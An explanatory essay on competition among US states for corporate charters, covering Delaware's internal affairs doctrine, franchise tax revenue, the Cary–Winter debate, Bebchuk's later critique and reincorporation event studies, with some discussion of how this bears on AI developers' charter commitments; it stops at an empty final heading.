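# Competition between US states for corporate charters, and the law that governs AI developers

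## How an American company chooses the law that governs it

Founders of a business corporation in the United States form it under state law, not federal law, by filing a short document called a charter with a state office. The charter names the company, lists the kinds of shares it may issue and can add special rules for running it. Founders may file in any of the fifty states, even one where the company has no office, staff or customers. Most large companies choose Delaware. Only one company in the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the biggest American companies by revenue, has its headquarters there, but 67% are Delaware corporations, according to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*.

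The choice matters because, under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company's directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company does business. A company can have all its offices in California and still be subject to Delaware law when its shareholders vote on a merger or sue its board. Few of its employees or investors can vote for the legislators who pass that law.

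States collect fees from the companies that incorporate in them, and their lawyers earn money from the disputes. A dissatisfied company can reincorporate, which means changing its state of incorporation by a conversion or merger, without moving its business. States therefore compete for incorporations, a rivalry known as charter competition. Scholars have argued for half a century over whether it produces law that favors managers, as William Cary wrote in 1974, or shareholders, as Ralph Winter replied in 1977. The argument has recently extended to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, and both commit to a public mission in their founding documents. How far such a mission binds anyone depends a good deal on the law of the state where the company is incorporated.

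### One company, two possible laws

Examen, a small software company that helped large firms manage their legal bills, had its headquarters in California and its charter in Delaware. In February 2005 it agreed to merge with a subsidiary of the publisher Reed Elsevier. The dispute that followed is a useful introduction to the vocabulary of corporate law.

Examen's shareholders elected its directors, and the directors ran the company and chose its officers. Directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A secret stake in Reed Elsevier would have put an Examen director's own interests in conflict with the duty of loyalty. Without such a conflict, the business judgment rule protects the board. A court presumes that the directors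 were adequately informed and acted in good faith, and it does not ask whether they got the best price.

If the directors had instead paid themselves improper bonuses, the injured party would have been Examen itself, and its board would have been unlikely to sue its own members. In such a case, a shareholder may bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any money going to the company. The shareholder must usually first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. Delaware law puts fiduciary duties on controlling shareholders as well as directors, because a shareholder with enough votes or influence to direct the company could push through a sale to itself on poor terms.

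The venture capital firm VantagePoint, Examen's largest preferred shareholder, had 1,392,727 of the 10,297,608 votes on the merger, about 13.5%. Under Delaware law, all the shares voted together and a simple majority was enough, so VantagePoint could be outvoted. Under California law, the preferred shares would have voted as a separate class. VantagePoint owned 83% of that class, so it could have blocked the merger on its own.

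VantagePoint relied on section 2115 of California's Corporations Code, which applies many of the state's rules on companies' internal affairs to certain companies chartered elsewhere. More than half of such a company's business, averaged over property, payroll and sales, must be in California, and holders with California addresses must own more than half of its voting securities. Examen sued in Delaware on 3 March, and VantagePoint sued in California five days later. The California court waited for the Delaware courts to rule. On 5 April the Delaware Supreme Court refused to stop the merger, which closed the same day.

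Justice Holland (2005) gave the court's reasons a month later in *Vantagepoint Venture v. Examen, Inc*. He wrote that only one state should regulate a company's internal affairs, because directors and shareholders need to know in advance which rules bind them. Section 2115 would make the rules depend on figures that can change, so a company might fall under California's rules one year and escape them the next because some shares had changed hands. Holland also held that the federal constitution, and not just Delaware's own practice, required this result.

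That last step is less secure than the rest. The US Supreme Court has praised the doctrine, most notably in a 1987 takeover case, *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America*, but has never made it a constitutional rule. A lawyer writing on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, pointed out that a California appeals court had upheld section 2115 against a constitutional challenge. Another commentary on the site doubted that the state's judges would follow the Examen ruling.

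New York has loosened the rule too. In *Eccles v. Shamrock Capital Advisors* (2024), founders of FanDuel, a betting company with a New York headquarters and a Scottish charter, accused its directors of undervaluing their side of a merger. The founders wanted New York law to apply because under Scots law directors owe duties to the company but not to its shareholders. New York's highest court applied Scots law, but only as a presumption, which can be overcome where the place of incorporation has a minimal interest in the matter and New York has a dominant one. *Dormancy and Delaware* suggests that states like California could gain a further opening from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a state law with large effects outside the state's borders. That is a forecast, since the case concerned pork sales and not corporate law. For now a company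 can generally count on the law of its chosen state to govern its internal affairs, though this is a little less certain than Delaware's judges claim.

### Where the chosen law stops

Section 2115 is a useful list of the internal matters that the state of incorporation governs, because its drafters had to specify what California law was meant to take over. It covers the election and removal of directors, their standard of care, the company's power to pay their legal costs, payments to shareholders, votes on mergers and the right to inspect the books. The Delaware courts also treat the conditions for bringing a derivative suit against directors as internal.

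The internal affairs doctrine does not decide how a company must treat people other than its shareholders, directors and officers. Holland put contracts and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) outside the doctrine because they involve the rights of third parties. Employee protections also developed outside it, as *Dormancy and Delaware* recounts, and so did consumer protection and product safety law. A Delaware company that sells to Californians must obey California's rules on advertising and dangerous products, and a state law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents would bind it in the same way.

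Income tax also depends on where a company does business. Delaware taxes corporate income at 8.7%, but only the share it attributes to Delaware, and since 2020 that share has depended on where the company makes its sales. A company that keeps only a registered office in the state and does no business there doesn't have to file a Delaware income tax return.

A company can escape a state's corporate law more easily than its consumer law. If it dislikes Delaware's rules on suits against directors, it can reincorporate in another state with a vote and some paperwork, but to escape California's consumer law it would have to give up its Californian customers. A promise about safety or the public good in an AI developer's charter falls mostly under corporate law, so the developer can change most of the rules that govern it by reincorporating.

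### From New Jersey to Delaware

Courts first stated the internal affairs doctrine in the 1860s, before the competition for charters that it supports. Vincent Buccola's *Opportunism and Internal Affairs* (2018) says the doctrine defines corporate law as a field. At first it hardly involved a choice, because most corporations operated in the state that had chartered them, and applying that state's law was common sense.

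Railroads let companies spread across state lines, which broke the link between where a company was chartered and where it did business. Legislatures were relaxing their terms for granting charters at the same time, and New Jersey began to offer one to any company willing to pay. Another state could have refused to honour New Jersey's law for companies operating within its borders, but a state that did so alone would have risked driving business away. States therefore kept the old rule of honouring the chartering state's law, even though the conditions that had made it sensible were gone.

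New Jersey kept its lead until 1913, when the legislature tightened the state's corporation law at the urging of the governor, Woodrow Wilson. In the usual account, companies then turned to Delaware, which had copied much of New Jersey's earlier statute in 1899. The order of events is not in doubt, but the claim that the amendments caused the move is partly guesswork. *Dormancy and Delaware* says only that they "presumably" put companies off, and their date does not show how many companies had already begun to look elsewhere, or why.

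Delaware's Court of Chancery specialises in corporate disputes and decides them quickly, without juries. The state's corporate statute changes nearly every year. A council of practising corporate lawyers in effect settles the amendments, and the legislature enacts them. These lawyers know the subject better than most legislators could, but they also make their living from the companies and investors who use the law. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* credits the state's success to its statutes, courts, lawyers and fast filing office. The report is promotional, but few people in the field would dispute that list.

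### What Delaware earns

Delaware charges corporations a yearly franchise tax for the charter itself, regardless of profit. The Delaware Department of Finance's *Corporate Franchise Tax* gives two ways to calculate the tax, and a company may use the one that produces the lower bill.

One method bases the tax on the number of shares the charter authorises. The tax is $175 for up to 5,000 shares and $250 for up to 10,000, plus $85 for each further 10,000. A start-up with ten million authorised shares would owe $85,165, which surprises founders. The alternative method charges $400 for each million dollars of a notional capital figure, based on the company's assets and share counts. For a start-up with few assets, this usually reduces the tax to a few hundred dollars.

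Either way, the tax is capped at $200,000, except for large listed companies, broadly those with at least $750 million in revenue or assets and at least $250 million in the other. If such a company would otherwise owe the $200,000 maximum, it pays a fixed $250,000. No company pays more than that, whatever its size. Losing one famous company therefore costs the state almost nothing directly, but losing a thousand of the largest payers would cost it $250 million a year.

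That would be about 3.6% of the state's general revenue, and Delaware collects far more from business entities overall. In June 2026 the council that forecasts Delaware's revenue, DEFAC (2026), estimated that the franchise tax and the annual charges on partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs, a more flexible business form) would bring in $1,891 million after refunds for the fiscal year ending that month. Filing fees would add $185 million, bringing the total to about 30% of the General Fund's net receipts of $6,971 million. DEFAC's *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026) puts the franchise tax on corporations alone at $1,316 million after refunds, or 19% of net receipts, which is less than people often suppose.

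Some sources give higher figures. The Delaware House Democrats' *Harris Introduces Legislation to Modernize Delaware's Corporate Fee Structure* (2026) gives about 37% of state revenue, and Bouthier's *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (2026) gives more than a third of the operating budget. The sources probably differ in what they count. Delaware also takes in dormant accounts and uncashed cheques held by companies, and Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* (2026) treats this unclaimed property as indirect corporate income. Including it raises the share to between 35% and 38%, depending on whether one subtracts refunds.

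Growth has stalled, at least on the corporate side. Franchise tax collections rose 0.2% in fiscal 2025 and an estimated 1% in 2026, while the S&P 500 share index gained about 20% and 18%. Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called two flat years in such a market "totally unprecedented" in WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers for the first time*. The cap must explain some of this, since a company already paying the maximum owes nothing extra when its value doubles, but Delaware also had a cap during earlier booms.

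In 2026, Delaware Governor Matt Meyer sought more revenue by proposing to raise the annual charges on LLCs and other non-corporate entities, while leaving taxes on corporations unchanged (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). The sponsors of the resulting bill, House Bill 400, said they wanted fees to match the cost of the service. A state might also set its charges this way if it worried about losing corporations in particular.

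### Three legal forms

Besides ordinary business corporations, Delaware charters two other forms that matter for AI developers. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. A charitable nonprofit has no owners and must devote its assets to its charitable purpose.

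The forms differ mostly in who can hold directors accountable. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders can vote directors out or sue them. Shareholders in a PBC can also vote directors out, but only those with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balanced competing interests, so the public that is supposed to benefit cannot sue over it. In a charitable nonprofit, a state attorney general is mainly responsible for holding directors accountable on the public's behalf. Both the attorney general of the state that chartered the charity and the attorney general of a state where it operates may have authority over it.

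A single enterprise can combine these forms. At OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls a Delaware PBC called OpenAI Group. The PBC's investors can sue, and it owes franchise tax like any other company. Attorneys general monitor the Foundation, which as an exempt corporation pays Delaware a $25 annual filing fee but no franchise tax.

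## The theoretical arguments: whom does the competition serve?

William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the federal agency that oversees the stock market, published *Federalism and Corporate Law* in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974. Other writers had already put Delaware's popularity down to its undemanding statute. Cary wanted to explain why the statute was undemanding, and why nobody should expect Delaware to tighten it. Loewenstein (2000), in *Delaware as Demon*, looked back on the article after 25 years. In his account, the argument runs roughly as follows:

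1. Managers decide where a company incorporates and whether it later moves.
2. Delaware can't do without the money that incorporations bring in, which Cary put at about a quarter of the state's revenue.
3. Managers' interests conflict with shareholders' interests, so law that gives managers more must give shareholders less.
4. Delaware's legislature and courts therefore favour managers, and if another state makes managers a better offer, Delaware will match it.

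Cary thought that states were in a race to the bottom, competing for companies by offering law that suits managers at shareholders' expense. He believed this explained why 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange were Delaware corporations in January 1973.

He took few of his examples from the statute. One was indemnification, a company's power to pay its directors' legal costs, which Delaware allowed more freely than New York did. Most of his evidence came from court decisions. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), an electrical equipment maker with more than 30,000 employees had pleaded guilty to fixing prices, and a shareholder sued the directors for failing to catch it. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors, holding that they had no duty to set up a system for detecting wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion, and that they'd had none.

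Cary also objected to *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971). Sinclair owned about 97% of a Venezuelan subsidiary and had it pay out $108 million in dividends over seven years, $38 million more than the subsidiary earned. A minority shareholder complained that Sinclair was draining the subsidiary to meet its own need for cash. The court applied the lenient business judgment rule to the dividends because the minority received its proportionate share of them. It made Sinclair prove fairness only where Sinclair had gained something that the minority had not.

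Either decision could be sound. Directors can't watch 30,000 employees, and the minority shareholders in *Sinclair* did get their dividends. Cary objected to the pattern, which he contrasted with federal decisions he saw as more even-handed. But he chose the cases himself, and, as Loewenstein points out, Delaware law did not then move steadily in managers' favour. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery narrowed the *Allis-Chalmers* rule, saying in *Caremark* that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for reporting problems to the board.

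Cary didn't think a single state could end the race, because a state that tightened its law would lose companies to the others. He thought federal incorporation was politically unrealistic and instead proposed federal minimum standards that would bind companies wherever they had incorporated. The standards would have set fiduciary duties for directors, officers and controlling shareholders. They would also have abolished non-voting shares, limited indemnification and put more decisions to a shareholder vote.

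### Investors set a price

Ralph Winter, then a Yale law professor and later a federal appeals judge, accepted that managers choose the state and that states compete for their business. In his 1977 reply, *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation*, he examined what happens to a manager who chooses badly.

Investors who see that a state's law lets managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense will pay less for shares in companies under that law. Winter relied here on the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that share prices reflect all public information, including the law. A company whose shares sell for less must pay more for its capital than its rivals do, so its margins shrink and its share price falls further. Eventually somebody buys the company cheaply, moves it to a state with better law and profits from the rise in its value, and the old managers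 lose their jobs. Managers who foresee this will choose law that investors like, and states that want their business will have to supply it, creating a race to the top.

Loewenstein notes that Winter didn't discuss the statutes and decisions that had persuaded Cary, but Winter's argument hardly required it. If investors think the rule in *Sinclair* is bad for them, they will pay less for Delaware shares. If they don't pay less, a critic of the rule is probably wrong about it. The weakest part of Cary's argument is his third premise, that whatever helps managers must hurt shareholders. For example, Cary saw indemnification as a gift to managers, but an investor might well want it, because people with money of their own won't join a board if one lawsuit could ruin them.

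The law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel developed Winter's view in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). They concentrated on flotation, when a company first sells shares to the public. According to Bebchuk's summary in *Competing Views on the Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (2022), they reasoned that buyers consider the state of incorporation when deciding what to pay, so a founder who picks bad law gets less for the shares.

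This can work without every buyer reading the Delaware code, as long as enough professional investors do. If founders bear the cost of bad terms, it is harder to explain why they often float companies with strong takeover defences, or with dual-class stock, which gives the founders' shares more votes than the public's. Easterbrook and Fischel presumed that terms common in the market are efficient. Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who has argued with them since the early 1980s, thinks such terms could well be inefficient. Easterbrook and Fischel's presumption is hard to test, because anyone who treats every surviving arrangement as efficient will never find a charter that counts against the theory.

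### A promise that Delaware can't afford to break

A company may operate for decades under the state law it chooses when it goes public, and legislators and judges will keep changing that law. Founders and investors therefore have to consider what the state will do later. New Jersey showed the risk in 1913, when it tightened its law on companies already incorporated there.

In *Law as a product* (1985), the Yale law professor Roberta Romano treated states as sellers, companies as buyers, and the franchise tax as the price. Companies are paying for future service as well as the present statute, so they want some assurance that the state won't neglect the law or turn it against them. Romano centred her theory on this problem. Delaware's dependence on the revenue gives companies that assurance, because if its legislators let the law go bad, companies would leave and the state would have to raise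 other taxes or cut spending.

This explains why a small state could beat much larger ones. The corporate franchise tax supplies about a fifth of Delaware's general revenue. The same sum would be less than 1% of California's, so California would lose little by offending every company on its register. Delaware has also spent a century building up specialist judges, precedents and lawyers, an investment that would be worth little if companies left. As a further safeguard, its constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature to change the corporation statute.

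Almost thirty years later, in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014), Romano still attributed Delaware's lead to credible commitment, together with network effects. Delaware law becomes more useful as more companies use it, because each dispute adds a precedent and more lawyers learn the rules.

The theory explains well why companies trust Delaware, but not whom its law will favour. Delaware loses revenue when companies leave, and companies leave when their boards propose it, so Delaware's promise is in effect made to boards. That commits Delaware to serving investors if they effectively control boards, as Winter thought, but just as firmly to serving managers if managers are free to please themselves, as Cary thought. Romano took Winter's side here mainly because of what happened to share prices when companies reincorporated. Another drawback of depending on the revenue is that companies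 can put pressure on Delaware by threatening to leave.

### The founder and the later manager

Winter's argument and Cary's can both be right, about different people. Bebchuk (1992), in *Federalism and the Corporation*, accepted that competition often gives states good incentives, but argued that it fails for rules that benefit managers a great deal at a small cost to share value, rules that protect managers from takeovers, and rules whose costs fall on outsiders.

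Suppose a firm is worth 100 to its shareholders under strict law and 96 under lax law. Lax law also gives whoever runs the firm private benefits worth 3. These are benefits the shareholders don't share, such as inflated pay or a job that's hard to lose.

| | Strict law | Lax law |
|---|---|---|
| Founder who sells all the shares at flotation and stays on as manager | 100 | 96 + 3 = 99 |
| Later manager who owns 10% of the shares | 10 | 9.6 + 3 = 12.6 |
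| Other shareholders, who own the remaining 90% | 90 | 86.4 |

The founder prefers strict law, because under lax law buyers would pay 4 less for the shares and the founder would gain only 3 in benefits. The later manager would gain the same 3 but bear only a tenth of the loss, or 0.4. The manager will therefore want to move to a state with lax law, even if well-informed investors price the shares with perfect accuracy.

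In general, a manager gains from lax law whenever the private benefits exceed the loss in value of the manager's own shares. With these numbers, a manager would prefer strict law only if they owned more than 75% of the firm, and few managers of large listed companies own close to that much.

A founder can choose lax law without cheating shareholders. If the private benefits were worth 5, the founder would choose lax law for a total of 101, and the buyers would have no complaint because they had paid only 96. Shareholders are harmed when they pay for strict law and get lax law later, which Bebchuk calls a midstream problem. He argues that even if every company went public with ideal rules, managers could later bring in bad changes or block good ones.

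Managers' need to raise more money from investors, which Winter might cite in reply, disciplines them less than it seems to. Suppose the firm raises 10 for a project worth 10 under strict law but only 9.6 under lax law. The new investors insist on shares worth the full 10, so the existing shareholders absorb the missing 0.4. A manager who holds a tenth of the existing shares loses only 0.04.

### When shareholders can say no

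A company normally needs its shareholders' approval to reincorporate. In the example, the other shareholders own 90% of the shares and would lose 3.6 from the move, so they should be able to stop it if their vote gives them real control over the decision.

Shareholders may have no real power to block the proposal if the company has dual-class stock. If the manager's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a manager who owns 10% of the shares has 52.6% of the votes. Even where every share has one vote, a shareholder with a thousandth of the company would lose only 0.004 and may not bother to read the proposal.

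Managers can also tie the move to something that shareholders want. Suppose the board combines the move with a tax saving worth 5. Shareholders who must accept or reject the whole package will vote yes because it raises the value of their shares from 100 to 101, although the saving alone would have raised it to 105.

Shareholders can reject a move that the board proposes, but they generally can't start one themselves. If the firm is under lax law and its shareholders want strict law, they have to wait for a manager to suggest the change, even though the manager would lose 2.6 by it. Shareholders also get no vote when the state where their firm is incorporated amends its statute, which changes the law for every company incorporated there at once.

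Investors who know all this will pay 98 for the firm at flotation if they see an even chance that it will end up under lax law. The founder can then expect 99.5 in all, 98 from the sale plus 1.5 in private benefits, whereas a reliable promise of strict law would have brought 100. Founders therefore have a reason to look for a state whose promises investors believe, as Romano's theory implies. But they need a promise that the law will stay strict, and a manager who takes over ten years later will not be looking for that promise.

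Managers also face more outside pressure than Cary or Winter allowed for. Loewenstein pointed out that neither had considered the growth of shareholder democracy or the stock exchanges, whose listing rules apply to a company wherever it is incorporated. Large funds now hold most of the shares in listed American companies, and they have staff or advisers to read the proposals. Managers therefore find it harder to win their approval for a harmful reincorporation than to win over many small investors, although the funds still can't initiate a reincorporation that would benefit them.

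Bebchuk proposes a federal rule that would let shareholders of public companies change the state of incorporation without the board's consent, along with an optional federal charter. The design is partly meant to answer people who distrust federal law. Easterbrook and Fischel objected to federal rules because companies can't escape a bad one: "it is harder to move to France than to Nevada." That is a strong objection to Cary's minimum standards but a much weaker one to Bebchuk's proposal, because companies could still choose any state and their shareholders would have more say in the choice. Anyone who trusts competition because it serves shareholders should find the proposal hard to reject.

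### Takeovers

Winter expected hostile takeovers, meaning bids that the target's board opposes, to remove managers whose choice of law had cost shareholders money. But bidders often pay 20% or more above the market price, so nobody would take over the firm in the example just to recover the 4 it loses under lax law. The threat of a takeover restrains only managers who do much more damage.

States also write much of the law that determines whether a takeover can succeed. In the 1980s, many passed statutes that let boards delay or obstruct hostile bids. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court approved the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount, diluting the bidder's stake. Managers benefit greatly from such protection because it can save their jobs. It also gives them less reason to worry about a low share price, so a weakness in takeover law makes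 weaknesses elsewhere harder to correct.

Bebchuk and Ferrell argued in *Federalism and Takeover Law* that states have an incentive to protect managers too much and that takeover law has developed accordingly. In their view, state takeover statutes have little policy basis, and states have given managers more freedom to fight takeover bids than even the most sympathetic commentators recommended.

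Takeover law has always troubled Winter's side. Easterbrook and Fischel agreed with Bebchuk that boards should not be able to keep a bid from reaching shareholders, but they also held that state law is presumptively efficient, and state law was giving boards more power to block bids. Winter conceded in 1989 that takeover statutes were a problem for his theory. One defence is that many states passed these statutes to rescue a single local employer from a bid, which looks more like ordinary lobbying than competition for charters. Delaware, the state with the most charters to lose, passed its statute late and made it relatively mild. This is a fair point about the statutes, but it doesn't explain why Delaware's judges accepted the poison pill, which gave managers stronger protection than most of the statutes did. Romano concluded in *Is Regulatory Competition a Problem or Irrelevant for Corporate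 Governance?* (2005) that competition had worked well "for the most part".

Bar-Gill, Barzuza and Bebchuk, in *The Market for Corporate Law*, turned this division into a formal model. In it, states choose which rules to offer and what to charge for them, and companies choose among the states. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their choice, competition produces the best rules on matters that have little effect on managers' private benefits, but not on those that have a large effect, such as takeovers.

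The most useful theoretical result in the debate is that competition can help shareholders on some rules and hurt them on others, so each rule has to be assessed separately. Managers have no reason to want confusing merger procedures or slow courts, so states that compete for managers should provide clear procedures and fast courts, which also benefit shareholders. But the same competition can hurt shareholders when the rules govern takeover defences or suits against directors and controlling shareholders. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) argue in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* that the evidence Winter's supporters cite is also consistent with this mixed effect.

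### Can competition make law stricter?

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, thinks neither race describes the competition correctly. *Corporate Charter Competition* (LoPucki 2019) argues that the system can produce only deregulation. Because companies can choose any state's law and still do business everywhere, they pick the states that regulate them least, states cut their rules to attract them, and the cycle repeats.

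In a summary of the same title on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, he added that states give power to managers and let them strike the balance with shareholders, through what he calls implicit contracting, rather than looking for the right balance themselves. A state doesn't need much legal expertise to compete this way. He also argued that Delaware has deliberately kept its statute vague so that its judges can make the law case by case to suit the state and its corporate customers.

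Even the founder in the example, who wants strict law, doesn't need a strict state, because a permissive statute lets the company write strict rules into its own charter. A state that loosens its law therefore becomes more attractive to managers without becoming less attractive to founders, which partly explains why states mostly move in that direction. Easterbrook and Fischel would accept much of this description. They wanted corporate law to consist mainly of default rules that companies could change, and they thought the result was efficient. They would disagree with LoPucki about whether it is good. A rule in a charter does give shareholders less security than a rule the state imposes, because a board and a majority of votes can usually amend the charter.

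One episode from the 1980s fits both views. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable for selling a company after a hurried two-hour meeting. The decision made the law stricter, so judges in the leading state could evidently rule against managers. It alarmed directors and their insurers, and the next year the legislature allowed companies to include a charter clause freeing directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, as LoPucki's theory would predict. But existing companies needed shareholder approval to add the clause, and shareholders at many of them gave it. Perhaps they weren't paying attention, or thought that directors in constant fear of lawsuits would run the company badly.

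Congress has imposed meaningful regulation on companies at least once without ending the competition for charters. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have independent audit committees and banned most company loans to executives, wherever the companies had incorporated. According to Bebchuk's history of shareholder protection, federal law has repeatedly added protections where state law was inadequate. LoPucki therefore goes too far when he says that no electorate, including the national one, could impose meaningful regulation without first ending the competition, which he considers nearly impossible. His argument is stronger for the states themselves, because a state that tightens its own corporate statute to regulate companies' internal affairs can reach only the companies that choose to stay.

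### People outside the company

In the late 1960s a New Jersey committee on corporate law wrote that the state couldn't use its corporation statute to protect investors, creditors, employees, customers or the general public, because companies would go to more hospitable states. According to Loewenstein, Cary and Winter both quoted this passage but went on to argue about investors.

Suppose a state with a strict law adds a rule that raises the firm's value from 100 to 102 but costs people outside the firm 20. The rule might let the firm pay out cash that its creditors were counting on, or make it easier to leave accident victims with nobody to sue. The founder chooses the law with this rule because the shares now sell for 102. The later manager's stake rises from 10 to 10.2, and the other shareholders' from 90 to 91.8. Nobody with a vote in the firm objects, although the rule leaves society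 as a whole 18 worse off.

None of the safeguards from the earlier cases helps here. Accurate share prices and a well-informed shareholder vote make the rule more attractive. Bebchuk's proposal to let shareholders choose the state would make no difference, since they would choose the state with this rule. The outsiders could in principle pay the company to give up the rule, since it costs them ten times what it earns the company, but they are scattered and may not learn of the harm until it's done.

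The state has little reason to refuse the rule either. Delaware has about 0.3% of the country's population. If the cost of 20 fell evenly across the United States, Delaware's residents would bear about 0.06 of it, while the state could charge up to 2 for a rule that companies couldn't get elsewhere. *The Content of Corporate Federalism* (Bratton and McCahery, 2004) raised this problem about Delaware, which charters firms that operate all over the country. If Delaware did refuse, another state could offer the rule and attract the companies.

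Loewenstein answers much of the worry about outsiders. He argues that they get their protection from laws that a company can't escape by reincorporating, such as commercial law for creditors and environmental law for the public. He thinks corporate law therefore has a limited effect on the wider public.

But this reply works only if another law covers the harm and someone can enforce it. Corporate law also affects how often companies break those other laws. In *Allis-Chalmers*, the buyers who overpaid for electrical equipment were outsiders, and federal antitrust law punished the company, but Delaware law decided whether its directors had to look for price-fixing. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders don't personally owe a company's debts, determines how much victims can recover when the damage exceeds the company's assets. Such gaps matter most when the law that would normally govern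 a new activity doesn't yet adequately cover it, and they are one reason to ask what a safety promise in an AI developer's charter is worth.

Ahdieh (2009), in *Trapped in a Metaphor*, argues that Cary and Winter conflated two competitions, one among managers for investors' money and one among states for charters. In his view, only the competition among managers restrains how they treat shareholders, and the competition among states doesn't drive a race to the top or the bottom. The example supports his view. States supply the law that the person choosing wants, which is strict law when a founder bears the whole loss from lax law or when shareholders can block a bad move, and lax law when a manager bears a small part of the loss and nobody can block the choice. We can't determine from theory how often companies are in each position.

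*The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (Kahan 2023) describes the "directional" debate as a question about whether firms, given the choice, will opt for rules that maximise shareholder value. Cary feared that they wouldn't and Winter expected that they would, but both measured how well shareholders did, so settling their argument would show only whether competition serves shareholders. By their measure, a rule that earns a firm 2 and costs everyone else 20 counts as a small improvement.

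## Studies of share prices and company value

Researchers can test Cary's argument against Winter's by looking at share prices. When a company announces a move to Delaware, its shares should fall if managers are moving it at shareholders' expense and rise if investors value Delaware law. Since the late 1970s researchers have checked this with event studies, which follow a company's shares over the few days when news comes out. They have also used valuation studies, which compare the value of Delaware companies with that of similar companies elsewhere.

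### How the two methods work

An event study starts by estimating how a share usually moves with the market, often from 180 to 250 days of trading before the news. That gives a predicted return for the day of the announcement. The abnormal return is the part that the prediction misses:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b is how strongly the share responds to the market, and a is its average return when the market is flat. Suppose a debt-free company is worth $1 billion, with a = 0 and b = 1.2. On the day it announces a move to Delaware, the market rises 1% and its shares rise 2.5%. The predicted return was 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 1.3%, or about $13 million. Shares often move that much for no visible reason, so researchers average over many companies. They usually call the average statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large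 less than 5% of the time.

Valuation studies use Tobin's Q:

Tobin's Q = market value ÷ replacement cost of assets

Companies don't publish replacement costs, so researchers normally substitute the value of the assets in the accounts. If the accounts of the same company show assets of $625 million, its Q is 1.6. The researcher then estimates an equation across thousands of companies:

Q = c + d × Delaware + (size, industry, debt and other controls) + error

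"Delaware" equals 1 for a Delaware company and 0 for any other, so d is the difference in Q between the two groups after the controls. If d is 0.08 and the average Q is 1.6, Delaware companies are worth 5% more than otherwise similar companies.

In an event study, the effect of other news from the same few days can look like a reaction to the law. A valuation study doesn't depend on timing, but its estimate of the effect of incorporating in Delaware includes any lasting difference between companies that the controls leave out.

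### When companies move

Romano's 1985 article *Law as a product*, which set out her theory of Delaware's commitment, contains the most influential event study. The study covered 150 companies that reincorporated between 1960 and 1982, most of them in Delaware, and found an average abnormal return of 4.18%. Romano has since argued that if moving raises the share price, it is hard to claim that competition for charters harms shareholders.

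Five later studies used similar methods. Pamela Peterson published hers in 1988, and two pairs of researchers, Bradley and Schipani and Netter and Poulsen, followed in 1989. Wang's dates from 1995, and Heron and Lewellen's from 1998. Bebchuk and colleagues set the results side by side:

| Study | Companies | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Romano (1985) | 150 | +4.18% |
| Peterson (1988) | 30 | +0.27% |
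| Bradley and Schipani (1989) | 32 | +1.04% |
| Netter and Poulsen (1989) | 36 | +0.93% |
| Wang (1995) | 145 | +0.97% |
| Heron and Lewellen (1998) | 294 | −0.15% |

The six studies average 1.16% when weighted by the number of companies. Most of that comes from Romano's own sample, and the other five average about 0.3%.

In her 2014 review, Romano adds two older studies and puts the average gain across all eight at 1.28%. She disagrees with critics who call this modest, because announcements of joint ventures, new products and capital spending typically move shares by less than 1%. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that shares also rise by about 1% when a company lets its shareholders vote by secret ballot, which few people think matters much. None of the original six studies found the substantial average loss that Cary's argument would lead one to expect.

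But companies choose when to move, so a rise in their shares may have other causes. Of Romano's 150 companies, 63 were pursuing a programme of acquisitions, which investors tend to welcome. Managers can also put the proposal to a vote when business is going well, and several of the studies found that the shares had been climbing long before the announcement. If a company moves to get better takeover defences, its shares may rise because investors guess that a bid is coming, which would hide the harm from the defences.

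Romano had sorted her companies by their reason for moving: acquisitions, takeover defence or something else. The returns did not differ significantly among the three groups, and she later took this to mean that investors were responding to the law and not to the companies' plans. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that the group averages differed a good deal and that the sorting was too rough to rule out a real difference. The sorting also relied partly on information that investors didn't have at the time, such as acquisitions in the following year.

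Heron and Lewellen dropped companies that had other important news, such as a dividend increase, and got the lowest average in the table. They also found that shares rose when a company reincorporated in another state to limit its directors' liability and fell when it did so to strengthen its takeover defences. Romano objects that the fall was significant only on the day of the shareholders' meeting, when the proposal was already public. This is a good reason not to rely on the figure for the fall, although the pattern fits the theory that competition serves shareholders on some rules but not on takeovers.

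Studies of the takeover statutes give that theory more support. In 1989, Jonathan Karpoff and Paul Malatesta examined 40 statutes in 26 states and found that share prices fell by about 0.4% on average, though only around the date of a newspaper report on the legislation. Delaware's statute caused no significant loss. Romano calls the research on takeover statutes the most compelling evidence against state competition, but she doesn't blame Delaware.

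### Are Delaware companies worth more?

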